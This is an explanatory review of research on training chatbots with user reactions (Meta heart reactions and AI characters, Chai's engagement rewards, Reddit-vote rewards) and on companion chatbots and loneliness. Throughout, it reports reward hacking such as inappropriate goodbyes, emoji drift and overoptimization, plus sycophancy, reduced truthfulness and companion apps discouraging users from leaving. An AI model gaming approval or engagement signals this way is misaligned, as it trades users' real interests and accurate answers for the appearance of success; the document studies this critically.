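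Wang and colleagues propose training a second model to estimate how readily people react, so that developers can separate this from whether people liked the reply. Their proof that the method removes the bias assumes that it estimates the hidden probabilities correctly. This is a strong assumption because a log records only the product of those probabilities. A reaction rate of 0.045% could equally mean that 45% of people liked the tax answer and 0.1% of those reacted. The researchers tested the method on explicit ratings, with some of the positive ones hidden, so it still needs a test on real reactions.

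### Predicting hearts, then training for them

Han and colleagues first used the heart model to predict changes in the rate of heart reactions. They used it to score replies to the same 10,000 prompts from ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta had measured in live A/B tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.80 and 0.99, but even 0.80 would be useful. The researchers suggest checking the score before each release, alongside tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, to block versions that would get fewer hearts.

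They then trained three new versions from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, both learned from annotators' choices between pairs of replies. Only the weight on hearts varied. For each prompt, the chatbot generated four replies and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
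|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts per million prompts in the live test | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

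The moderate version earned 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the aggressive version earned 28% more. The aggressive version's gain amounts to 280 extra hearts per million prompts, and 998,720 replies still got no heart. The 95% confidence interval runs from 187 to 374 extra hearts per million for the aggressive version and from 7 to 187 for the moderate one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The moderate version's gain could therefore be due to chance.

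The heart model's average score rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the number of hearts, but both figures lie within the confidence intervals. So there is no clear sign that training broke the model's ability to predict hearts. In Gao and colleagues' terms, the gap between the predictor and its labels stayed small. The problem came from the second gap, between the labels and what people wanted.

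Han and colleagues report a 4% loss in helpfulness for the moderate version and a 16% loss for the aggressive one. Since Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, the difference in scores is more informative than these percentages. Under the helpfulness model, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer a typical baseline reply to a typical aggressive one about 56% of the time. They would prefer the baseline reply to a typical moderate one 52% of the time.

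The researchers attribute this trade-off to a limited optimization budget, since training that goes into earning hearts can't also go into being helpful. Hearts and helpfulness otherwise tended to rise together. Hearts and safety conflicted, because people seldom leave a heart when the chatbot refuses a request, even if it is right to refuse. Removing unsafe examples from the heart model's training data barely reduced this bias, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it. Safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point in both versions, so the paper's claim to have maintained safety is slightly overstated.

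### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

The most visible change was in tone, as replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their average length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where users had already left most of their hearts.

The chatbot also tried to end conversations too often. People often leave a heart as a closing gesture, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model couldn't account for the possibility that a good conversation might cause both the heart and the goodbye. This is an example of causal Goodhart, because adding a goodbye to a conversation doesn't improve it.

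In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it answered that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version said goodbye every time. Both heart-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one of the paper's comparisons, a user was having a bad day. Both replies offered to talk, but the baseline then asked what was on the user's mind, while the reply with the higher heart score offered a list of resources.

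Picking the best of four replies can spread a rare habit quickly. If 0.72% of replies contained "bye" and such a reply always won, the share of winners containing it after a single round would be

1 − (1 − 0.0072)⁴ ≈ 2.8%

This matches the aggressive version's final rate only by coincidence, because the actual training ran for about 10,000 steps and goodbyes can't have won every time.

The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% gain. Even if adding "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, adding it to another 2.1% of messages would raise the total number of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone, though farewells without the word "bye" may have contributed.

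Han and colleagues saw reward hacking in the aggressive version but not in the moderate one, where they found no repeated goodbyes. I think the distinction is less clear. The moderate version had about a third of the aggressive version's gain in hearts, but about 60% of its increase in "bye" and all of its drop in follow-up questions.

Training a chatbot on an approval signal can therefore lead it to end conversations that training for engagement would lead it to prolong. For example, if a user says thanks for a recipe, the reply "Enjoy your dinner, bye!" might have a 0.4% chance of getting a heart and a 10% chance of getting another message, compared with 0.1% and 50% for "Shall I suggest a dessert?" A model that predicts hearts would score the first reply higher, and a model that predicts continued conversation would score the second higher, but neither measures whether the recipe was good.

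Companion apps can respond very differently to goodbyes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) sent farewell messages to six such apps and cataloged replies that tried to keep the user from leaving, for instance by ignoring the farewell. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) suggests that a reward for longer conversations could also encourage expressions of romantic interest. In the logs it studied, a message expressing such interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. This is only a correlation, but so was the link between hearts and "bye", which training exploited.

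The live test didn't establish whether Meta's conversations got shorter, because Han and colleagues report hearts per prompt and not the length of conversations. Shorter conversations could also explain some or all of the 28% gain in hearts per prompt. If people leave one heart per good conversation, and conversations shrink from ten prompts to eight, the heart rate rises by 25% with no extra hearts. A 22% drop in length would produce the full 28%. I doubt that conversations shrank that much, but a count of hearts per user would have shown whether people left more hearts.

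Users may also change what they ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a chatbot can improve its average results by steering people toward easier tasks, and recommends comparing versions separately on each important kind of prompt. Han and colleagues broke their results down by type of conversation, which guards against part of this problem but can't correct for shorter conversations of the same type.

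To prevent misplaced goodbyes, Meta's researchers suggested rewarding hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the scores together. A goodbye could still earn a reward when the user was leaving, but not in answer to a greeting. They left this for future work.

### Are users better judges than annotators?

Han and colleagues argue for using heart reactions because paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the goals or values of the chatbot's users. The aim is to satisfy those users, and for many requests the argument is persuasive. An annotator can't know whether a suggested present would suit the user's sister, or whether a consoling message consoled anyone. Reactions also arrive in enormous numbers, and nobody has to pay for each label.

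But hearts, like ChatGPT's thumbs clicks, mostly reflect the preferences of the people who leave them. A company can at least recruit annotators from different backgrounds and require them to judge every reply they are given.

Factual accuracy is a more serious problem for the argument. The researchers read through messages with hearts and found that users did reward factual answers that seemed correct. But the trained model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, probably partly because users, like the people who vote on ChatGPT's answers, often can't tell whether a reply is correct. An annotator with time and a search engine can catch some of the mistakes they miss. Han and colleagues concluded that the heart model was probably useful only for improving tone or style. This is a much narrower claim than saying users' reactions should replace annotators' judgments,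 and their own experiment still relied on annotators to judge helpfulness and safety.

Even a reward that affects only tone may reduce accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. Training three of the models on cold replies did not consistently increase errors, so fine-tuning in general doesn't seem to be the cause. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company could easily miss the damage.

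Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to imitate warm examples, with no helpfulness reward to counter the loss of accuracy, so their figures may not apply to Meta's chatbot. Han and colleagues didn't report how often their three versions got facts wrong, but their largest gains in hearts came in emotional conversations, where the risk seems greatest.

Written complaints show the value of user feedback better than hearts do. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to revise replies that users had objected to in real conversations, with or without seeing the objection. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with the objection and 70% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did so 53% and 26% of the time. When only the revision based on the user's objection had fixed the problem, a stronger model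 acting as judge preferred it 34% to 54% of the time, so users had evidently noticed things that the judge missed.

Those success rates come from another automated judge, and human checkers agreed only weakly with its verdicts on the real conversations. An earlier paper, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), was less encouraging because it found that training on users' feedback improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. The two findings are compatible, since fixing a reply that a user complained about is easier than learning a general lesson from the complaint. A heart gives a model even less to learn from because it doesn't show which part of the reply the user liked.

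## Companion chatbots trained to keep people talking

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character, and people talk to it mostly for the sake of talking. Unlike a chat about a tax question, these conversations have no natural end, so a developer can easily come to treat longer ones as better. Chai Research, which runs a companion app with millions of daily users, built a reward model on that assumption in 2023. Meta later used a far more elaborate system to optimize its AI characters for engagement.

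### Chai's labels from user behavior

Ranking replies by hand is slow and expensive, and annotators may not know what strangers will find engaging. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) therefore took its labels from the behavior of Chai's users. If a user stopped writing, the researchers blamed the most recent replies. One version of this rule gave a 0 to the last two replies in a conversation and a 1 to all the earlier ones. Another rule gave a 0 to any reply the user had asked the app to regenerate.

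Blaming the last replies for the end of a conversation is crude, because people also stop for unrelated reasons, such as their train arriving. These interruptions are random, so they average out over millions of conversations, but natural endings do not. A reply that wishes someone good night will nearly always get a 0, and a reward model trained on such labels will presumably steer the chatbot away from it. Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions had the opposite problem and said goodbye too often.

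Chai's reward model was a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with as few as 124 million parameters. The chatbot was about fifty times larger, and the team had fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-N sampling, does not change the chatbot's weights.

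A small edge on each reply can make conversations much longer. If a user has the same chance c of answering every reply, then

average number of replies = 1 / (1 − c)

If the chance of keeping the user after any one reply, c, is 0.90, a conversation has 10 replies on average. Raising c by only 0.04, to 0.94, increases the average to almost 17 replies, or 67% more.

Irvine and colleagues report conversations up to 70% longer than without the reward model, and retention more than 30% higher. They write that the longer conversations translate into the higher retention, but the two figures come from different tests. In the month-long test that measured retention, conversations grew by 24% at most:

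| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another version of the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that predicted only whether people would continue produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. The one that predicted requests for another version barely lengthened conversations but brought back more people. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Asking for another version is a small complaint, so this label comes closer to measuring approval. The pattern fits but doesn't prove the two-selves model, in which the impulsive self can prolong a visit but the reflective self decides whether to make another. A developer who maximized only conversation length would have missed more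 than half of the available gain in retention.

Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies. These ratings made a poor training signal, because 84% of them were the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star replies lengthened conversations by about 1%, which could be chance. Models trained to avoid the lowest ratings lengthened them by 9% to 10%. Avoiding bad replies seems to matter more for keeping people talking than finding excellent ones.

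### How Meta improved its characters

Nie and colleagues describe 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which users can create and share. Meta built seven before the public launch in July 2024 and tested eight more on the public over the following months.

To make each new version, the team sampled recent conversations and had annotators rank pairs of replies by how engaging they were. Annotators also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. The team then retrained its preference models on the rankings and used the models' scores to choose examples for fine-tuning and as the reward in reinforcement learning. After a week-long A/B test, the cycle began again with conversations from the new version. In one test, training on prompts from the latest version instead of older ones raised engagement per active user by 10.6%.

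The annotators' rankings were a weak training signal. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. A preference model trained on these judgments agreed with a randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time, up from 59% before training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised its accuracy from 67% to 71%. Most of the disagreement presumably arose because people find different things engaging. Meta could still make measurable gains with the model because it applied the model to a very large number of replies.

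### Breadth, depth and the gains

Meta judged each version by two measures, breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of days on which a user engages at all, averaged over everyone in the test. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, per active user.

Suppose that four people take part in a seven-day test. One writes 70 messages spread over all seven days, another writes 10 over two days, a third writes 4 on a single day, and the last never opens the chat. Then

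breadth = (7/7 + 2/7 + 1/7 + 0) / 4 ≈ 36%

depth = (70 + 10 + 4) / 3 = 28 messages

If the person who wrote four messages had written none, breadth would have fallen to 32%, but depth would have risen to 40 messages. A version can therefore increase its depth by driving away casual users, so a gain in depth means little unless breadth does not fall.

These are the results for the eight versions tested after the launch. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a preference model scores the new version's reply above the old version's. Meta trained one preference model on conversations with the public and another on internal conversations with staff and contractors.

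| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

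Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their figures support six, since version 8 slightly lowered breadth. Only four versions had statistically significant gains in both. Those gains are still large for a mature product. If each version replaced the one before and its effect lasted, the eight results would compound to about 20% more breadth and 75% more depth.

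Pictures, as well as better replies, raised engagement. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as that version's whole gain. In version 10 the characters began sending pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for that version's higher engagement.

The effects may also fade, as the appeal of warm chatbots did in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. A seven-day test would mostly capture the early period, when a new style is most appealing.

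### What went wrong with version 12

The two preference models gave opposite results for version 12. Its win rate was 70.7% on user traffic and 43.7% on internal traffic, which under the Bradley-Terry formula correspond to a typical lead of 0.88 points and a typical deficit of 0.25. In the A/B test, depth fell by 2.9%, consistent with the internal model's result. The margin of error was 2.7 points either way, so the real loss could have been anywhere from about 0.2% to 5.6%.

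Nie and colleagues blame overoptimization against the user-traffic model. The internal model was trained on different conversations, so it didn't make the same mistakes. A second predictor is useful because a developer usually can't tell from one score whether the chatbot has improved or merely produces replies that the predictor overrates.

The preference model may not have caused all of the odd behavior, such as the growing number of emojis. In a separate experiment, the team removed emojis from replies before scoring them, so emojis couldn't directly earn reward. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, probably because a chatbot copies the style of earlier messages in a conversation. When one version uses more emojis, they appear in the conversations used to train the next version, so emoji use can grow even if it isn't rewarded.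 The team started cleaning up the training prompts as well as the preference data.

Nie and colleagues say that later versions kept to the 65% limit on win rates that Meta set after version 12, but their appendix lists a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic for version 14. That version had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done well. The gap between the two preference models looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12, but 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. Any threshold is still partly a guess, because there is only one clear failure to learn from.

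### Why Meta kept user signals out of the reward

Besides rewarding flattery and responding to the type of conversation, Meta's models of users' reactions had two other faults that made them unsuitable as a direct reward. People seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one; they usually save their thumbs-up for the final answer. A chatbot rewarded for thumbs-ups would therefore learn to skip the question and write a long answer instead. The models also relied too much on the mood of earlier messages. If a user is already delighted, almost any reply will get a high score, so the chatbot earns little extra reward for a good one.

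Meta still used its predictions of whether a user would keep talking or give a thumbs-up as extra scores for ranking candidate replies, and it fine-tuned the characters on the highest-ranked ones. This is less likely to exploit a predictor's errors than thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. But the predicted chance that a user will keep talking still affects which replies the characters learn to imitate.

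All these precautions are meant to keep a bad predictor of engagement from lowering engagement; they aren't designed to protect users. If version 12 had raised depth by 20%, Meta would have counted it as a success under this process, whether the extra messages came from people enjoying a story or from people who had stopped calling their friends. The internal preference model couldn't have distinguished the two cases either, because its annotators also ranked replies by how engaging they were.

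Nie and colleagues describe the product as supporting entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they report no measure of users' well-being. They tracked safety violations, needless refusals and whether characters stayed in role, which improved greatly. They also tracked the share of the chatbot's replies with positive sentiment, which rose from 47% in the first version to 63% in the eighth, but this doesn't measure how users felt. Chai measured conversation length, retries, ratings and retention, so its paper doesn't show whether users' well-being improved either.

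### Experiments on loneliness

The case for companion chatbots starts with the relief they give right after a conversation. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports experiments in which talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person did. The relief came back each day over a week of use. Feeling better for an hour every evening is a real benefit, and many people wouldn't realistically have a friend to talk to instead.

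It is much less clear that people become less lonely over time. In an experiment in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a random fellow student, chatting with an AI called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, and students felt less negative after talking to it than after journaling. But only those who texted a person were less lonely at the end.

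The researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it, and students were more likely to return support to a person than to Sam, the chatbot. After the study, they were also more likely to keep texting a human partner than to keep using Sam. The senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, cautions that students have plenty of chances to meet people, so a companion chatbot might do more for isolated older adults.

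*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 people either chat with Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had become more of a habit than Replika had, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). These results suggest that not every companion is addictive, though paid participants who were told to use an app may react differently from people who sought one out.

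In the largest experiment, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Half of the 12,365 participants were in the AI group, according to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026). The AI group enjoyed the conversations, but by the end they were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group, and they ate dinner alone more often.

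This doesn't necessarily contradict Guingrich and Graziano, because a study with fewer than a hundred people in each group could easily miss an effect that one with thousands would detect. Guingrich and Graziano also gave participants a different task and compared them with a control group that played games every day. Fréget and colleagues' comparison is well suited to showing what happens when people add personal AI conversations to ordinary life. But most of their participants weren't necessarily using companion apps, and being told to confide in a machine every day might itself make some people dwell on their problems or feel alone.

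Kirk and colleagues' trial comes closest to testing the chatbot's design, because it randomly assigned people to warmer or colder versions of the same model. People found moderately warm versions the most engaging, and they also became most attached to those versions. A developer who chose the most engaging level of warmth would therefore also have chosen the level that produced the most attachment, even without measuring attachment.

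For every 23 people who talked to the warm versions instead of the cold ones, about one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less. Combining warmth with emotional topics, as companion apps usually do, raised this to one in every 11. People assigned to emotional topics also ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This may mean only that talking about politics did people more good.

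### What heavy users can and can't show

Experiments like these last a few weeks, but people can use companions for years. Studies of existing users cover longer periods but leave cause and effect uncertain.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to different kinds of topics. In the revised version of the paper, these assignments had no significant effect. But people who chose to use the chatbot for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers accounted for how they had started out. Because the researchers did not randomly assign time spent, something else, such as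 a bad month, could have caused both the loneliness and the longer chats.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a participant who felt sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be nobody else to talk to. In such a case, the loneliness came before the reliance on the chatbot, although that reliance may still make the loneliness harder to escape.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular platform for AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more a year later. People who used it for companionship at the start also tended to use it more intensively a year later. Intensive use and companionship use may therefore reinforce each other, which would benefit a company that trains its chatbot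 for engagement.

More intensive use at the second survey went with lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues attribute this link mainly to heavier users spending less time with others in person. They estimate that indirect path by multiplying two associations:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 more well-being. Multiplied together, these figures imply only a tiny link between chatbot use and well-being through time with others. The second survey measured all three at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. Unhappy people might see less of their friends and then turn to a chatbot. Nearly two-thirds of the original users didn't answer the second survey, though the researchers tried to correct for this in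 parts of their analysis.

Other surveys found the opposite for some groups. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human ties. But among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. A large Japanese survey, cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, likewise found the strongest link between companion use and well-being among lonely people. Both findings fit Dunn's suggestion that isolated people have more to gain, but neither study tested it. Osmonbekov also mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Without a comparison group, such a result can't show how many would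 have felt better anyway.

Companions probably give real but short-lived comfort, and there is no good experimental evidence that they cure loneliness over several weeks. The evidence of lasting harm is newer and rests heavily on the French experiment. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, reports that dependence and the loss of human contact have been documented in some groups of users, but that no one has yet measured how much companions cause either across a population.

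None of these studies compares a companion trained for engagement with the same companion trained for something else. Meta and Chai could run that experiment more easily than anyone. A trial needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in loneliness. Chai's retention test had at least 10,000 in each group. Most app users ignore questionnaires, so a company would have to invite many more people than it needed. But both companies already randomly assign enough users to different versions to make this feasible.

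### What California and New York restrict

Lawmakers in both states have concentrated on children. On 10 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Adults may therefore get the same protections if a company decides that checking ages is too expensive or would deter users. The law is part of a package that also limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

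New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a bill in October that bans 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human, encourage self-harm or have lewd conversations with children. Companies will have to check users' ages and offer at least one way to do so without government identification. Hochul presented the law as building on the state's earlier restrictions on addictive social media feeds.

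Stopping a chatbot from posing as a person removes one way of building attachment, but probably not the main one. The participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew they were talking to an AI and grew attached to it anyway.

A limit on sessions deals with engagement more directly, though it would affect Meta's two measures differently. It would reduce depth, because a child who has reached the limit can't send more messages. Breadth counts only the days on which someone engages at all, so a child who used the whole allowance every day would still score 100%. A company could obey the limit and still choose whichever version brought the most children back each day.

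## Reddit votes as a reward for language models

Meta and Chai could train on users' reactions because millions of people were already talking to their chatbots. Researchers without their own app often turn to Reddit, a discussion site divided into thousands of topic forums called subreddits. Users vote comments up or down, and a comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. If one answer to a question scores 80 and another scores 5, the voters seem to have labeled a preference pair for free.

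An upvote is a judgment, so it is closer to approval than to engagement. But Reddit also uses scores to decide which comments people see first, much as other feeds use predicted engagement. A high score can therefore lead to more votes as well as indicate that people liked the comment.

### What a score records besides quality

*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) reports an experiment in which Reddit posts were randomly given one upvote or downvote. On average, a single upvote raised a post's final score and a single downvote lowered it. The paper also estimates that only about 0.25% of daily visitors vote on what they view.

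A comment's score also depends on its timing and the size of its audience. An early comment has more time to collect votes, and a dull comment in a busy subreddit can outscore a good one in a quiet subreddit.

Votes also reflect what each community enjoys. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) found that the winning stories on a short-story forum often had a twist, a punchline or surprising humor. Voters on advice forums seem to have different tastes. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) studied 20 of these forums and found that voters favored formal language over personal experience and cheerfulness. It also found that toxic comments did very slightly better than others.

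Scores do carry some signal. *The Language of Approval* (2025) studied posts from 100 subreddits and concluded that wording itself affects how a community receives a post. It also found a persistent gap between what communities' rules prescribe and what their members respond well to.

### Turning votes into fair comparisons

Microsoft researchers Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove some of these distortions in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* by comparing only replies to the same comment, posted within an hour of each other. Of their 133 million training pairs, 40.7 million were based on votes, and others were based on how much discussion a reply started. Votes and the number of direct replies had a correlation of only 0.35. Given the comment "I love NLP!", the model ranked "Me too!" last on every measure. It ranked a link to a textbook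 highest for upvotes and a question about how NLP works highest for starting a long conversation.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, uses a stricter rule. It includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. Suppose one comment appears at 9:00 and another at 11:00. If the later comment scores 80 and the earlier one 50, the later one scored higher despite having two fewer hours to collect votes. If the scores are reversed, the earlier comment may have scored higher only because more people saw it, so the dataset excludes the pair.

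A model trained on the Stanford data picked the preferred comment 72% to 73% of the time, but did poorly on subreddits unrelated to those in its training data. According to the dataset's description, the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, and voters who can see a comment's score may vote in line with it.

Fein and colleagues show how much careful filtering matters. They applied the same timing rule to stories, required a clear difference in votes, and removed pairs until longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to timing reached 65% accuracy on their test. Correcting for timing but not length raised accuracy to 70%, but the model strongly preferred longer stories. With all the filters, only 43,827 pairs remained, but the best model trained on them reached 78%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose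 chatbot they tried as a judge, reached 73%.

The choice of website can matter as much as the filtering. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared three copies of one model, each trained on 800,000 pairs from a different site: Reddit, Quora or Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The models were then tested on ordinary people's preferences between chatbot replies. The Reddit model picked the preferred reply 55.1% of the time, the Quora model 60.2% and the Stack Exchange model 62.8%. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics forum did equally well, at 62.9%. Perhaps people who vote on proofs reward clear and correct answers, which chatbot users also want. The team then trained on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and left Reddit out.

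*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) also used predicted votes as a reward. A language model received 10 points for a comment predicted to get a positive score and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored the size of the score because subreddits differ so much in population. A separate reward subtracted up to 10 points for toxicity.

### How KARMA turns scores into a reward

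In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) wanted to teach chatbots to sense when a joke, sympathy or a blunt answer is appropriate. They collected about 400,000 comments on 80,000 posts in 14,000 subreddits. They counted a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to.

This rule adjusts for the size of the audience. A reply to a comment with 500 points needs 200, while a reply to a comment with 5 points needs only 2. But a new comment starts with 1 point, so a reply to a comment with 2 points passes the threshold of 0.8 without any votes. The paper mentions no minimum score that would exclude such cases. The rule also doesn't correct for when replies to the same comment were posted.

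The reward model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, took as input the post, the comment being answered, some rival replies and the reply to be scored. Its input didn't include the name of the subreddit, the author or the time. It classified 70.8% of comments correctly, and given one rewarding and one unrewarding comment, it would score the rewarding one higher 75% of the time.

In one training example, a poster asks why people are so uncurious when their phones can answer almost anything. The rewarded reply, "AI didn't kill curiosity, it just made distraction way easier than learning," is neat and easy to agree with but offers no evidence.

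Scott and Roberts then used this reward to train six models from the Falcon, Llama and Pythia families, ranging from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. One version answered prompts from a dataset of ordinary chatbot conversations, and the other answered Reddit conversations. Here are the results for the largest model in each family:

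| Model | Humor (higher is better) | Toxicity (lower is better) | Sycophancy (lower is better) | Truthfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | 0.512 | 0.068 | 0.470 | −21.6 |
| Trained on chat | 0.528 | 0.038 | 0.355 | −35.1 |
| Trained on Reddit | 0.535 | 0.078 | 0.210 | −38.4 |
| Llama 8B, original | 0.509 | 0.069 | 0.998 | −23.0 |
| Trained on chat | 0.512 | 0.070 | 1.011 | −36.2 |
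| Trained on Reddit | 0.516 | 0.093 | 1.103 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B, original | 0.499 | 0.078 | −0.003 | −26.8 |
| Trained on chat | 0.510 | 0.039 | −0.010 | −34.9 |
| Trained on Reddit | 0.515 | 0.057 | 0.002 | −21.0 |

The gains in humor are statistically significant but tiny. The largest, for the small Falcon model, was from 0.498 to 0.527. If the test contains as many jokes as serious sentences, guessing would score 0.5, so these models could still barely tell the two apart.

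Toxicity fell in five of the six models trained on chat. Training on Reddit conversations raised toxicity in both Falcon models and in Llama, but lowered it in the three Pythia models. So a reward learned from Reddit doesn't necessarily make a chatbot abusive, but the risk is higher when the model is also trained on Reddit conversations.

Sycophancy also fell in five of six models after training on chat, but the overall drop wasn't significant, and the Pythia models had already scored close to zero. The main evidence comes from the two Falcon models, which became much less sycophantic, especially after training on Reddit. That might be because most people who vote on a reply didn't write the comment it answers, whereas ChatGPT's users rate replies to their own prompts. This explanation is only a guess, since Llama became more sycophantic.

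### Why truthfulness fell without any Reddit text

The truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, consists of questions about popular misconceptions. All six models scored worse on it after training on chat, even though that training included no Reddit comments. Their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell by at most 0.01, so lost knowledge alone probably doesn't explain the decline. Scott and Roberts conclude that the problem lies in the reward itself.

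A reward model trained on votes can pass voters' tastes on to a language model without showing it anything they wrote. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis. One reply explains that studies haven't found a link, and another jokes that Grandma was right all along. If voters tend to like confident one-liners, the reward model gives the joke a higher score, and training makes similar replies more common. Voters who believe the myth won't correct it. Removing toxic or false text from the prompts doesn't help, because the preference for one-liners comes from the reward model's scores.

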